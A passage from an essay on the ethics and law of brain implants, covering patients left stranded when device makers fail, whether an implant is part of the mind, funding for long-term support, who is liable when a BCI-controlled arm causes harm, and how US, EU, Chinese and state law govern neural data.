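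By then the company was already phasing out the Argus II. According to Fierce Biotech, it began doing so in 2019 and nearly ran out of money soon afterwards. It dismissed most of its staff in March 2020, and in June an auction house sold about 700 items from its laboratory, as Information Age reports. Early that year Doerr had learned that he would get software to improve his vision. *Their Bionic Eyes are now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) recounts how he then heard rumours and phoned his therapist at the company, who told him that she and her colleagues had just lost their jobs and that he wouldn't get the upgrade. Terry Byland, who had an implant in each eye and had acted as a spokesman for the technology, learned of the decision secondhand.

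Doerr later developed severe vertigo, and his doctors wanted an MRI scan to rule out a brain tumour. They needed to know whether a scan was safe with the implant, but nobody at Second Sight answered the phone. The company later said that the layoffs had left it unable to maintain its previous level of support. Doerr told Science Friday that it had offered him lifetime support, which he had learned to take as "the life of the company making the promise". In 2022 Second Sight announced plans to merge with a firm that makes drug-delivery implants.

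As far as these accounts show, Second Sight did not switch off anyone's vision. The implants worked until something broke, and then nobody could repair them. Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it shut down as she changed trains in the New York subway. It never worked again, apparently because of a fault, and she kept it because removing it was risky. Strickland and Harris note that after the company collapsed, every other wearer could lose their vision in the same way if a single wire broke.

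A similar case to Second Sight is Autonomic Technologies, which made an implant for cluster headaches and ran out of money in late 2019. The University of Basel reports that more than 700 people lost the use of the software that controlled the implant. One of them, an electrical engineer named Markus Möllmann-Bohle, has kept his working himself with a great deal of effort. Most of the others' implants stopped working long ago.

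### Rita Leggett's warning light

Rita Leggett, an Australian who had had epilepsy since birth, joined a trial by the Seattle company NeuroVista in 2010. Christine Kenneally tells her story in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021). A surgeon laid a strip with sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain and ran wires under the skin to a transmitter in her chest. Computers learned the electrical pattern that preceded her seizures from about half a dozen recorded examples. A unit she carried then showed a red light when a seizure was likely, usually about fifteen minutes ahead. (Vooijs and colleagues describe the device as stimulating the brain, but it only gave warnings.)

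The warnings gave her enough time to take medication, and her seizures fell from three a month to none, according to AusDoc's *What happens when medical device companies 'abandon' patients with experimental brain implants?*. She began to bake, bathe and make plans without fear. In interviews for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017), she said of the device, "it was me, it became me".

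NeuroVista ran out of money after spending 70 million dollars on the technology and the trial, and in 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that the implant had to come out. If a lead broke or the site became infected, there would be no company to help. Leggett did not want to lose the implant, and her husband looked into a second mortgage so that she could keep it. The team let her have it for as long as they could, and she eventually agreed to have it removed. Nobody offered her counselling afterwards. When Kenneally visited her more than six years later, she wept and said that she missed her device.

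She consented in the sense that she signed, but lack of money had already ruled out the option she wanted. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed her over six years and concluded that removal had "robbed" her of capacities the implant had given her. They believe hers is the first reported case of lasting harm of this kind. It is only one case, and some of her loss was surely medical, since she no longer had a warning in time to take her medication, but she also described losing a part of herself.

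Others in the same trial felt differently. Hannah Galvin's unit flashed constantly because it was correctly detecting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, most of which she hadn't known about. She felt that someone else was inside her head, became depressed, and was very relieved when surgeons took the device out. Another participant mostly ignored the warnings and "wouldn't say" that the technology was an integral part of them. Fifteen people received the implant, ten completed the trial, and the predictions worked very well for three.

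### Whether an implant is part of the person

Leggett's description of her device resembles a well-known theory of the mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that something outside the head is part of the mind if it does work that we would readily call mental if it happened inside the head. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he has written in it.

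They also saw that this mattered morally, because if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, stealing it harms him much as damaging his memory would. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* extends the reasoning to implants, which can be more closely connected to a person's mental processes than any notebook. If an implant is part of someone's mind, a legal right to mental integrity might protect the implant too, and disabling it would be closer to injuring the person than to ending a service.

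Leggett's device fits the theory fairly well. Some people with epilepsy have a strange feeling before a seizure, and nobody doubts that this feeling belongs to their minds. The red light gave her a similar warning, it was always with her, and she had come to trust it. But she had to look at the light, just as Otto has to read his notebook, so anyone who thinks a notebook is only a useful object can say the same of her implant.

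A common objection is that depending on something does not make it part of you. A person with diabetes depends on insulin without being partly made of it. Many wearers would agree. One man interviewed for *What is it like to use a BCI?* said it usually felt like using a tool. *Becoming more oneself?* describes patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who seldom thought about their stimulators. One called hers a part of her, but only in the sense that she forgot about it, as someone might forget about an artificial hip. But *Consent in flux* quotes a woman who went from saying that she had moved the robotic arm to saying "I moved my arm."

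These reports can't settle the question, because Clark and Chalmers' test depends on what a thing does for a person and how reliably, and little on how it feels to the person. An implant could pass or fail the test whether its wearer loved it or regarded it as a tool. Philosophers also still dispute their theory, which makes it a weak basis for law.

Much of the practical case does not depend on whether the implant was part of Leggett's mind. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) concludes that researchers and sponsors would have a duty to maintain it even if it only supported abilities located in her brain, though the duty would be stricter if it was part of her mind. This seems right, because taking away someone's wheelchair is a serious wrong even though nobody thinks the chair is part of their mind.

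The theory makes more difference to what counts as an injury. If a company sent a signal that disabled a working implant, it would be doing something to the wearer, so the comparison with injury would be strong. Second Sight stopped repairing devices, which is more like a doctor closing a practice than hurting a patient. The comparison with injury is stronger if a company that stops repairs has also locked the implant, because it is then preventing anyone else from repairing it.

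Legal scholars Quigley and Ayihongbe, who write about "everyday cyborgs", ask whether damaging a prosthesis connected to the nervous system is personal injury or damage to property, and who should control the software inside an implant. Hospitals can treat a removed implant as the patient's, to keep, discard or donate. But the company may only have licensed the software, and could argue that it is taking back its own property when the licence ends. A lender that paid for someone's artificial hip can't have it surgically removed when the payments stop, and a software licence should not give a company more power than that. The licence could reasonably let the company withhold new features, but not disable the version a person already relies on.

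The objection that no firm can fund a device for ever is harder to answer, because a bankrupt company can't pay whatever the law says. A duty can have a time limit, though. Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, drew up a definition in 2024 with a group that included two people with implants. On their definition, a company or research team abandons a patient if it does any of the following:

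- fails to tell the patient, before consent, what support there will be or that there will be none
- fails to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support during the device's labelled lifetime
- fails to deal with immediate needs, such as an infection or reprogramming
- ends a trial without having addressed continued access in the consent process or made a reasonable effort to provide it to those who benefit

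In their view, ending a trial because the device is unsafe or ineffective is not abandonment, as long as participants knew this could happen, are told when it does, and get help finding other treatment. They leave open who should pay for removal.

### Paying for support in advance

US courts have given trial participants little help. Foulkes and colleagues describe cases in which people with Parkinson's disease sued the drug company Amgen for ending their supply of an experimental treatment. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to order Amgen to continue, because the company had not signed the participants' consent forms or made them a clear promise, and the researchers' assurances could not bind it. The court also noted evidence of brain damage in monkeys and doubts about whether the treatment worked. Foulkes and colleagues hope that courts will treat brain implants differently because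 their wearers are so vulnerable. But the court's reasoning about contracts would apply equally to implants, so a written promise from the sponsor would probably protect participants better than a judge's sympathy.

Since 2013 the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on medical research, has required sponsors, researchers and governments to plan before a trial starts how participants will get beneficial treatments after it ends. The US National Institutes of Health now requires a long-term care plan for some grants. In a survey of 66 people who had run neural implant trials, 88 percent said they had included plans for access in their ethics applications, and 77 percent said they had included them in the consent documents.

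However, a plan may not include any money. Participants who read on a form that "there will be no support" are informed, but they also bear the whole risk and may have no other treatment. One participant quoted by Vooijs and colleagues admitted he "did not really focus on the end" because he was hoping for relief.

Setting money aside before the first operation would deal with this more directly. Suppose support costs *c* a year for *L* years, removal at the end costs *R*, and savings earn interest at rate *r* after inflation. The fund needs, for each implant,

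c × (1 − (1 + r)^−L) / r + R / (1 + r)^L

At 3 percent interest, a company would have to set aside about 39,000 dollars per participant to cover 12 years of support at 3,000 dollars a year, followed by removal at 13,000 dollars. For NeuroVista's fifteen participants, the total would have been 585,000 dollars, less than 1 percent of what the company spent. A separate trust would have to hold the money, because creditors could otherwise claim it if the company went bankrupt.

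In the same example, 3,000 dollars a year per wearer would be too little for a small trial. Fifteen wearers would provide 45,000 dollars a year, not enough to employ one engineer, whereas 350 would provide about a million, enough for a small team. Keeping a device working involves fixed costs, so the smallest trials need the most money per person. Some ethicists therefore worry that a duty of lifelong care would stop researchers from running small trials.

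Insurance would spread the cost among manufacturers. If one in five fails while people still depend on its implants, and all of them contribute, each would pay roughly a fifth of the 39,000 dollars, or 7,800 dollars per implant, plus the insurer's expenses. A careless company might drop an unprofitable product sooner if it knew the insurer would step in, so companies with weak finances should pay higher premiums. NR Times' *New plan could aid injured brain implant patients* (2025) describes a separate proposal to compensate people harmed by brain implants without requiring them to prove fault. That would help someone who had a stroke during surgery, but someone whose implant still worked and had only lost its support might not count as harmed.

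Neither a fund nor an insurer can repair an implant that only its maker understands. In a report that cited Second Sight, Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council recommended that manufacturers provide instructions that another organisation could follow to maintain and remove their devices. Shared standards for batteries, connectors and programming equipment would help more, because one team could then look after implants from several failed companies and spread the fixed costs across them. Making the code public when support ends would also help that team. Standards could hold back a young technology if regulators set them too early, but battery connectors seem safer to standardise than decoders.

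These measures work best together. Regulators and funders could require sponsors to pay into a common fund and deposit repair instructions before a trial begins, with public money covering part of the cost for small academic trials. The fund should pay for maintenance or removal, whichever the wearer chooses, because Leggett and Galvin wanted opposite things from the same device.

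## Who is responsible when a hybrid causes harm

The wearer of an implant has agreed to some of its risks, but a bystander injured by the wearer's robotic arm has not, and may reasonably ask who should be held responsible.

People usually hold someone responsible for an act if he controlled it and knew what he was doing. A brain-computer interface (BCI) complicates this. *When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) compares two hypothetical men who punch someone during an argument. Sam uses his own arm, then says he didn't mean to. Few people would excuse him, because people control their arms well and know what a punch does. Bob says the same, but he uses a robotic arm with a BCI that moves it when he vividly imagines a movement. He may have decided to punch, or only pictured it, or the BCI may have mistaken some other signal for a punch.

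A person can imagine a punch in detail without throwing it, because moving an ordinary arm takes a further decision. A decoder that responds to imagined movement may trigger the punch without that decision. Rainey and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows what marks the decision in the brain, so even the most practised wearer will have incomplete control. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* (Mehta, 2025) describes some of the resulting movements as voluntary but unintentional. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, plays chess by imagining the cursor moving. If he pictured two moves and the implant played the one he was about to reject, he would have imagined that move voluntarily but not intended to play it.

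### One burn with three possible causes

Suppose a paralysed woman, Ruth, steers a robotic arm with an implant, and the arm tips a mug of hot tea over her brother Paul's hand, burning him. This could have happened in several ways. Ruth may have been annoyed with Paul and imagined shoving the mug at him, and the decoder treated this as a command. Or she may have steered away from the mug, but the copilot inferred that she wanted a drink and pulled the arm back. Or, if her implant also stimulates her brain to treat depression, a recent increase in current may have made her so quick to anger that she threw the tea on purpose.

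When the decoder misreads her, Ruth does not control whether the movement starts, though she may know that vivid images sometimes trigger the arm. When the copilot overrides her command, she controls the command but not what the arm does with it, and she doesn't know which goal the copilot has inferred until the arm moves. The thrown tea is harder to classify, because the arm does what she wants and she knows that tea burns. But Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that a responsible person must also be able to decide freely and choose among alternatives, and the stimulation may have weakened that ability.

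The other people involved could have foreseen and prevented different things:

| | Decoder misreads her | Copilot overrules her | Stimulation makes her angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Knew of occasional misfires; could keep hot drinks away from the arm | Could pause the copilot if she had seen it make such mistakes | Might not notice the change; could ask Paul to report it |
| Clinician | Could raise the decoder's threshold | Could limit the copilot's help | Could warn her, check on her after the increase and lower the current |
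| Manufacturer | Could measure the misfire rate and require a separate "go" signal | Could make the arm stop when the two commands conflict | Could warn doctors about mood changes and limit sudden increases |
| Model developer | Could train the decoder on movements that people imagine but don't intend | Could test the copilot on crowded tables with people nearby | Little, unless its model sets the current |

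None of them could have predicted this burn at this moment, but most of them could have predicted burns of this kind.

### Whether learning machines leave nobody responsible

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. An instruction manual describes what a machine will do, so the operator is responsible while the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

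A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and its maker could not have predicted it. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors, even when everyone involved has done their work well. Matthias concludes that nobody controls such a machine well enough to be justly held responsible for what it does. Society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

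In Ruth's case, responsibility depends largely on whether her decoder was locked or adaptive. If the company could have tested the exact version that misread her, it is hard to argue that there is a responsibility gap.

But people are often responsible for risks whose details they couldn't predict. Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues argued in a 2018 legal analysis that a person can be negligent merely by using a machine that "may foreseeably produce unforeseeable consequences", according to a summary by INTERFACES, a European research project on the ethics of BCIs.

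Anticipating an appeal to statistics, Matthias wrote that even if 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly, this guarantees nothing about a particular lift and doesn't settle who is responsible when it fails. His reply is somewhat persuasive about blame. If a company tested its decoder carefully, disclosed that it misfires once in 10,000 movements and offered a safeguard, blaming the company for that one misfire seems unfair. The reply is much less persuasive about compensation, because society can decide in advance who pays for the errors it expects. Matthias himself notes that taxes and insurance can spread the cost of an accident that is nobody's fault, so Paul need not bear the cost of his burn even if nobody deserves blame for it.

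### What a wearer takes on by using the device

Many people think the wearer remains responsible because she chose to use the device. The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* describes ethicists who compare her to a driver or a dog owner, and cites a survey in which most BCI researchers held users responsible for what they do through the device. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021) summarises a German survey in which Schmid and colleagues found strong support for the same view. In another study, they found that users themselves tended to deny responsibility when an action failed or did harm.

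Rainey and colleagues take a more qualified position and would treat actions through a BCI mostly like other actions, perhaps as a complicated use of tools. Criminal law often defines an act as a willed movement of the body, and Ruth's body did not move. Read literally, that definition would let her throw tea at people without criminal liability, so Rainey and colleagues want to broaden it.

Rainey and colleagues also note that partial control can both reduce and increase blame. Ruth deserves less blame for a movement she could not fully control, but she took a risk by using a device she knew she could not fully control, as an untrained driver does. In their view, how much blame the wearer deserves depends on whether the wearer needs the device. Nina depends on a brain-controlled wheelchair in daily life, while Rick uses one for fun. If each runs into a bystander, Rick is more to blame because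 he had no need to take the risk. For Nina, they borrow the idea of "reasonable adjustment" from British employment law, which requires employers to accommodate disabled workers.

Nina's need for the wheelchair doesn't excuse every harm she causes with it. She is blameless if the wheelchair malfunctioned, or if she saw the bystander but could not correct the wheelchair's course. She is responsible if she ignored the chance of hitting someone, and perhaps also if steering took so much of her attention that she didn't notice anyone. To guard against carelessness, Rainey and colleagues suggest making the wheelchair avoid people automatically. That might well prevent accidents, but it would also make the designer of the automatic steering partly responsible for any that still happened.

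One objection is that this view punishes people for bad luck. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns that people who depend on BCIs may deserve more blame and legal punishment than others because of factors beyond their control. Someone with an ordinary arm could picture the same shove and hurt nobody. Ruth also had little choice about using the arm if the alternative was to wait for someone else to lift every cup.

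The best reply is to hold her responsible for her precautions and not for her mental images. She can decide where to put a mug of hot tea, and whether to pause the arm during a quarrel. She is therefore partly responsible if she knew about the misfires and did nothing, but hardly responsible if the copilot overruled a correct command. Her responsibility for the thrown tea depends partly on what she knew about the stimulation. If her doctor had warned her about anger and she noticed it but told nobody, she resembles someone who drives after taking a medicine that makes them drowsy. If she had no warning, or the stimulation kept her from noticing, her decision to accept the implant is a poor reason to blame her. Rainey and colleagues would treat crimes committed through a BCI like any others because such crimes rest on criminal intent, but that doesn't settle cases where the device may have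 helped produce the intent.

Bublitz and colleagues would make users strictly liable for unforeseeable errors, so users would have to pay for the harm even if they had been careful. They also suggest judging negligence more leniently when a device restores a lost ability. Strict liability would be hard on Ruth unless she had insurance, as drivers do. Her insurer would pay Paul quickly and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

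### Dividing responsibility by control

It seems natural to extend the rule about Ruth's precautions to everyone in the table, making each answerable for what they could control. Ampovska (2026) similarly argues that the EU's new product liability rules shift risk to whoever has most control over an AI system's final safety configuration.

However, control may be spread so thinly that no one seems to have enough of it to be held responsible. AIhub describes harms in which no single actor controlled every link in the causal chain. Linking several people's brains, which a later section covers, would add more links. A share of control over a movement also doesn't directly determine a share of responsibility. Suppose Ruth steers the arm away from the mug, but a weak decoder delivers only half her command, so a copilot with 40 percent of the weight outweighs her and pulls the arm into the mug.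 The arm would have moved away if the copilot had been off or the decoder had delivered her full command. The burn required both faults, so the copilot's 40 percent weight doesn't make its developer 40 percent responsible.

Responsibility should depend on each party's ability to prevent the harm at reasonable cost, not on its share of the movement. The manufacturer could have made the arm stop whenever the two commands conflicted near a person, which would have prevented the burn despite both faults. Even when control is thinly spread, many legal systems let an injured person claim the whole sum from any one of the parties liable for the same harm. If the burn cost Paul 20,000 euros, and the manufacturer and model developer were 70 and 30 percent responsible, he could collect all of it from the manufacturer, which could then recover 6,000 euros from the developer. This view fits Paul's case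 better than the other two because it judges Ruth by what she could actually do and still gives Paul someone to claim from.

### What Paul could claim in the European Union

Paul could argue in court that someone was careless or that a product was defective. In the EU, claims about carelessness mostly follow national law. He would have a reasonable case against Ruth if she ignored known misfires, and against her doctor if the doctor raised the current without warning her or checking on her afterwards. Proving that a company was careless with its AI is harder. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member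 said the AI Act was enough.

A person can bring a claim over a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Rules from 1985 still cover the implants people already have. Under the new directive, Paul must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product.

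Software now counts as a product, and according to the directive's recitals, AI developers count as manufacturers. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Its control lasts as long as it can supply updates. A company therefore probably can't escape liability by arguing that its decoder learned the faulty behaviour in Ruth's kitchen. This closes much of Matthias's gap for compensation. The company can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence.

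Paul's claim is strongest if the copilot overrode Ruth's command. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm, and an arm knocking over tea against its user's command looks like an obvious malfunction. If Ruth had been careless with the mug, the manufacturer would still owe Paul the full amount, though her carelessness could reduce her own claim if she had burned herself.

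Responsibility is harder to assign when the decoder misreads an image, because it may have worked as designed. Whoever set its threshold accepted occasional misfires so that Ruth could do more. In a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, İpek and colleagues argue that the directive is still suited mainly to stable products with identifiable technical faults, and that it leaves gaps when harm comes from value judgements built into an algorithm, from continuous adaptation or from long chains of responsibility. The directive addresses part of this criticism by taking learning and updates into account. But it doesn't specify how many misfires are acceptable for a given gain in independence, so the first judgments may depend heavily on expert witnesses.

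If Ruth threw the tea, Paul would have trouble proving a defect in a stimulator that delivered the current her doctor had set. Ruth might have a claim of her own, because the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which would presumably include mania but not becoming less patient with her brother. Her doctor is not a manufacturer, although a hospital can become one if it substantially modifies a device outside the maker's control and then puts it into use. The directive does not cover volunteers who write free control software without any commercial activity, as some people with diabetes do.

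The directive's time limit also suits implants poorly. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A brain implant may last longer than ten years, so someone injured by one in its twelfth year could be too late to claim unless a substantial modification had restarted the period.

### Why a US claim might fail

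In the United States, Paul could also sue Ruth or her doctor for negligence. A claim against the manufacturer could fail even if the design was poor. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a heart catheter, the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks state claims that would impose safety requirements beyond those the FDA set when it fully approved a device. High-risk implants generally need this full approval. The American Council on Science and Health's *My Subconscious Made Me Do It* points out that because lawsuits are so often unavailable, patients' safety depends more on how thorough the FDA's review is.

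Claims that a company broke FDA requirements can survive. Paul would have a much better case if the company released a retrained decoder that had failed the tests in its FDA-approved change plan than if the decoder had passed tests that were too easy.

Whether AI software counts as a product is also unsettled. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes US courts as reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially if it only gives information or advice. A copilot that moves an arm is easier to classify as part of a product, and plaintiffs increasingly make that argument about software embedded in medical devices. Still, with the same evidence about the same copilot, Paul could be compensated in Lisbon and receive nothing in Chicago.

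### What the device would have to record

All these claims depend on what happened in the seconds before the tea spilled, and witnesses would not be much help. Ruth may sincerely feel that she caused a movement she didn't cause, and Paul saw only the arm. A court would need several records, all timed by the same clock:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Brain signals, decoder output, confidence and threshold | Whether the decoder found a clear command or a borderline one |
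| The copilot's inferred goal, command and weight | Whether it opposed Ruth |
| The final command and the arm's measured movement | Whether the hardware was at fault |
| Software versions, settings and who changed them | Which party could have prevented the burn |
| Stimulation current over the previous weeks | Whether an increase came before the anger |
| Warnings, pauses and vetoes | What Ruth knew and tried to do |

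With the saved signals and the exact software version, engineers could replay the moment with the copilot off. If the arm moved away from the mug in the replay, the copilot was a necessary cause of the burn. For a decoder that keeps learning, the replay works only if the device regularly saves copies of its weights. If a device moves the wearer's own muscles, the most useful signals are those from before the movement, because in Serino's experiment the imposed movement changed what the decoder read.

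Records can also make Ruth's account of a misfire more or less believable. Suppose she had immediately reversed 30 of 100 earlier movements in which the decoder's confidence was barely above the threshold, but only 1 of 100 in which it was close to 100%. If its confidence was barely above the threshold for the movement that pushed the mug, a misfire is quite plausible. But high confidence wouldn't prove that she meant to push it, because a vivid mental image can look much like a command. According to *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery*, intended harm may be especially hard to tell from a decoding error in young patients, whose frontal lobes are still developing.

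In the case of the thrown tea, the record can show only that the woman's anger followed the increase in current. Her doctor could restore the old setting and see whether the anger faded, but that would not show whether she could have restrained herself that afternoon.

The manufacturer will usually hold most of these records. Under the EU directive, once Paul has shown his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. But a company can disclose only what it has, so this rule gives it little reason to keep detailed logs. A court can also presume a defect if Paul shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which would help him if no logs existed. İpek and colleagues want devices to be traceable and insurance to fill the remaining gaps.

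The logs contain recordings of Ruth's brain, so she has her own interest in them, even though she may not be a party to the case. The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and requires courts to consider third parties' interests. An arm that continuously overwrote its detailed recordings, and saved the last few minutes only after a collision, would preserve most of the evidence about the burn without keeping years of her brain activity.

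## What laws and regulators control

Liability law does little to settle who else may keep or use the recordings of Ruth's brain. Device law, privacy law and human rights law are all relevant, but they differ in when they let a wearer act. A rule gives her control if it lets her stop something beforehand, for instance by refusing consent, and only a remedy if she or an official can respond only afterwards.

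### What approval of a device covers

Before a high-risk implant goes on sale in the United States, the FDA must find reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that the FDA oversees every BCI placed inside the body because an implant alters the body's structure and function. A company would probably need the agency's permission even to sell an implant for video games.

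How closely the FDA regulates a worn device depends largely on what the company claims it does. A headset sold to treat a medical condition is a medical device, but the agency pays little attention to low-risk products that promise only better focus or calmer meditation. Zhu, Zhao and Li point out in *Paradigm Shift in Global Governance of Medical Brain-Computer Interface* that the FDA judges a device's purpose mainly from promotional material, so a company can sometimes avoid review by changing its advertising.

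Once a device is approved, US doctors may use it for purposes the FDA never reviewed, so a stimulator approved for tremor could be used to treat low mood. Insurers don't have to pay for an approved device. Officials at Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, told GAO that evidence good enough for the FDA may not be good enough for them. For example, proof that an implant lets people move their fingers might win approval, but Medicare would want to see that they can feed themselves.

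The FDA also does not decide who may sell the recordings. GAO describes a child with a speech impairment who practises with a brain-reading headset under a therapist's supervision and plays games with it at home. The therapist's records fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which applies to most health-care providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. The game company is none of these, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, oversees how it handles data from the same headset.

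The FDA enforces its own decisions and can order a recall. A wearer can report a fault but cannot make the agency act on it. Approval therefore protects wearers without giving them control. In the United States, full approval also blocks many lawsuits against the manufacturer, which can leave wearers without a remedy.

### The same implant in three legal systems

The three largest jurisdictions for BCIs each apply their medical device rules to the implant and their personal data rules to the recordings. None has a general law written specifically for BCIs.

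| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets an implant go on sale | FDA | A notified body, meaning an inspection organisation that a member state has authorised | National Medical Products Administration |
| What the maker must show | Safety and effectiveness | Safety and performance as intended | Safety and effectiveness |
| Main rules on brain recordings | HIPAA in health care; FTC and state laws elsewhere | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal Information Protection Law |
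| Who can enforce the data rules | Federal and state officials; seldom the wearer | Data protection authorities; the wearer, by complaint or lawsuit | Regulators; the wearer, by lawsuit |

For implants, the difference between the American and European tests for approval is probably not as large as Zhu and colleagues suggest, because EU law normally requires clinical trials for implants too. NEO entered China's special review for innovative devices in August 2024 and was approved 19 months later, when no implanted BCI was on sale in the United States. Yet Zhu and colleagues describe Chinese approval as slow and American approval as flexible.

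The differences over data matter more to a wearer's control. Under the GDPR, recordings from a medical implant are health data, which companies may process only on limited grounds. The best known is explicit consent, which the wearer can withdraw, but treatment and some research can rest on other grounds, so a hospital doesn't always have to ask. *When Thought Becomes Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats all neural data as specially protected in the EU, while Zhu and colleagues think some recordings from consumer devices may not be. Recordings from a gaming headset are the most likely to escape protection if they neither identify the user nor reveal anything about health.

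Chinese law requires separate consent for processing sensitive personal information, and new consent whenever the purpose of the processing changes. If Huashan Hospital had collected Xu's recordings only to treat him, it would need his consent again before training an AI model on them. A form that mentioned AI training from the start might avoid the second request, although using one signature to cover every purpose fits badly with the rule on separate consent. Ethics committees are meant to catch such problems, but Zhu and colleagues object that institutions in China review their own research, which creates a conflict of interest.

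The EU also regulates what a device does to its user more than the other two do. Its device rules cover headsets that electrically stimulate the brain for non-medical reasons, but not headsets that only record. Under its AI Act, a medical BCI would probably count as high-risk, and a BCI built to manipulate its wearer could be illegal. National authorities enforce these rules, so the rules protect wearers but give them little direct control.

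### An implant and a wristband in four US states

By mid-2025, four US states had passed laws on neural data: Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. All four added neural data to an existing privacy law, but they defined it differently. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the definitions.

One device is an implant in the motor cortex that sends its recordings from the wearer's home to the manufacturer. Another is a wristband like Meta's Neural Band, which uses electromyography (EMG) to measure the electrical activity of muscles through the skin. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's survey *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), some users can write a WhatsApp message by moving a finger on any surface, and the band detects the intended movement before it is visible.

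The implant measures the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). The wristband is harder to classify. Nerves in the arm belong to the peripheral nervous system, but the band detects signals from the muscle fibres those nerves activate. Its maker could argue that it measures muscles, and a user could reply that the muscle signals are valuable only because they show what the nerves are doing.

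| State and start date | Implant | Wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Only if the company uses or means to use the data to identify someone | Same condition |
| California, January 2025 | Yes, with extra protection only if the company infers characteristics of the wearer | Probably, unless muscle signals count as "nonneural" |
| Montana, October 2025 | Yes by definition, but the law may not reach the company | Unclear, because the law excludes "motor activity" |
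| Connecticut, July 2026 | Yes | No, because the law covers only the central nervous system |

Colorado defines neural data broadly, but its law protects such data only as a type of "biological data", a category limited to data used to identify people. Companies rarely use brain recordings for that, so Victory doubts that the law covers many consumer cases, if any. A company that already knew who the implant wearer was could fall outside the law if it studied her recordings for signs of depression.

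Under California law, a company that detects depression from a wearer's signals is surely inferring a characteristic of hers, while one that detects her intention to move a cursor left probably is not. The extra protection would therefore begin when the company started using her signals for something besides running the device, which seems a sensible threshold.

Montana's legislators added neural data to a genetic privacy law but, apparently by accident, left it binding only organisations that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data. A BCI company that does neither may have no duties under the law.

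General privacy laws also tend to exempt health records that HIPAA already covers, so they matter mostly when recordings go straight to a company. They often apply only to large businesses. A 2026 bill in Virginia would have applied to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents, or 25,000 if they earn most of their revenue from selling data. Colorado has a similar threshold. An implant company with a few hundred users might never reach it, while the maker of a popular wristband easily could.

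Where the laws apply, Colorado and Connecticut require consent before a company processes sensitive data, which gives the wearer some control. In California she can limit a company's use of the data, but only by telling the company to do so. If a company ignores her in any of the four states, she depends mainly on officials, usually the attorney general, to enforce the law.

### Vermont's rights without enforcement

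Cooley (2026), another law firm, counted nine new bills on neural data in six states in the first six weeks of the year. Virginia's failed in committee in February. Vermont's governor signed a much weaker version of H. 814 in the spring.

As introduced, H. 814 covered stimulation as well as data. It defined "conscious bypass" as manipulating someone's brain activity with electrical or optical stimuli without their awareness. The bill would have barred manufacturers from allowing their BCIs to be used this way unless the wearer had agreed in writing to each category of action. Consent obtained through a bypass would not have counted. Manufacturers would have faced penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and wearers could have sued.

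These rules would have suited a self-adjusting stimulator rather well. A person with epilepsy could have agreed to pulses that stop seizures and refused any that alter mood. The rule on consent would also have addressed part of the difficulty with patients who ask for more current while the current is influencing them. (It might have missed many existing devices, though, because the bill defined a BCI as a device for interacting with a computer, and a seizure stimulator isn't obviously one.)

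The law that the governor signed instead recognises six rights, including mental privacy, freedom of thought, the right to change one's mind about a neurotechnology, and protection from unauthorised changes to mental functions "critical to personality". Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the law neither explains how people can exercise these rights nor provides a means of enforcing them. If a Vermonter changed her mind about an implant and the company ignored her, this law would give her no official to complain to.

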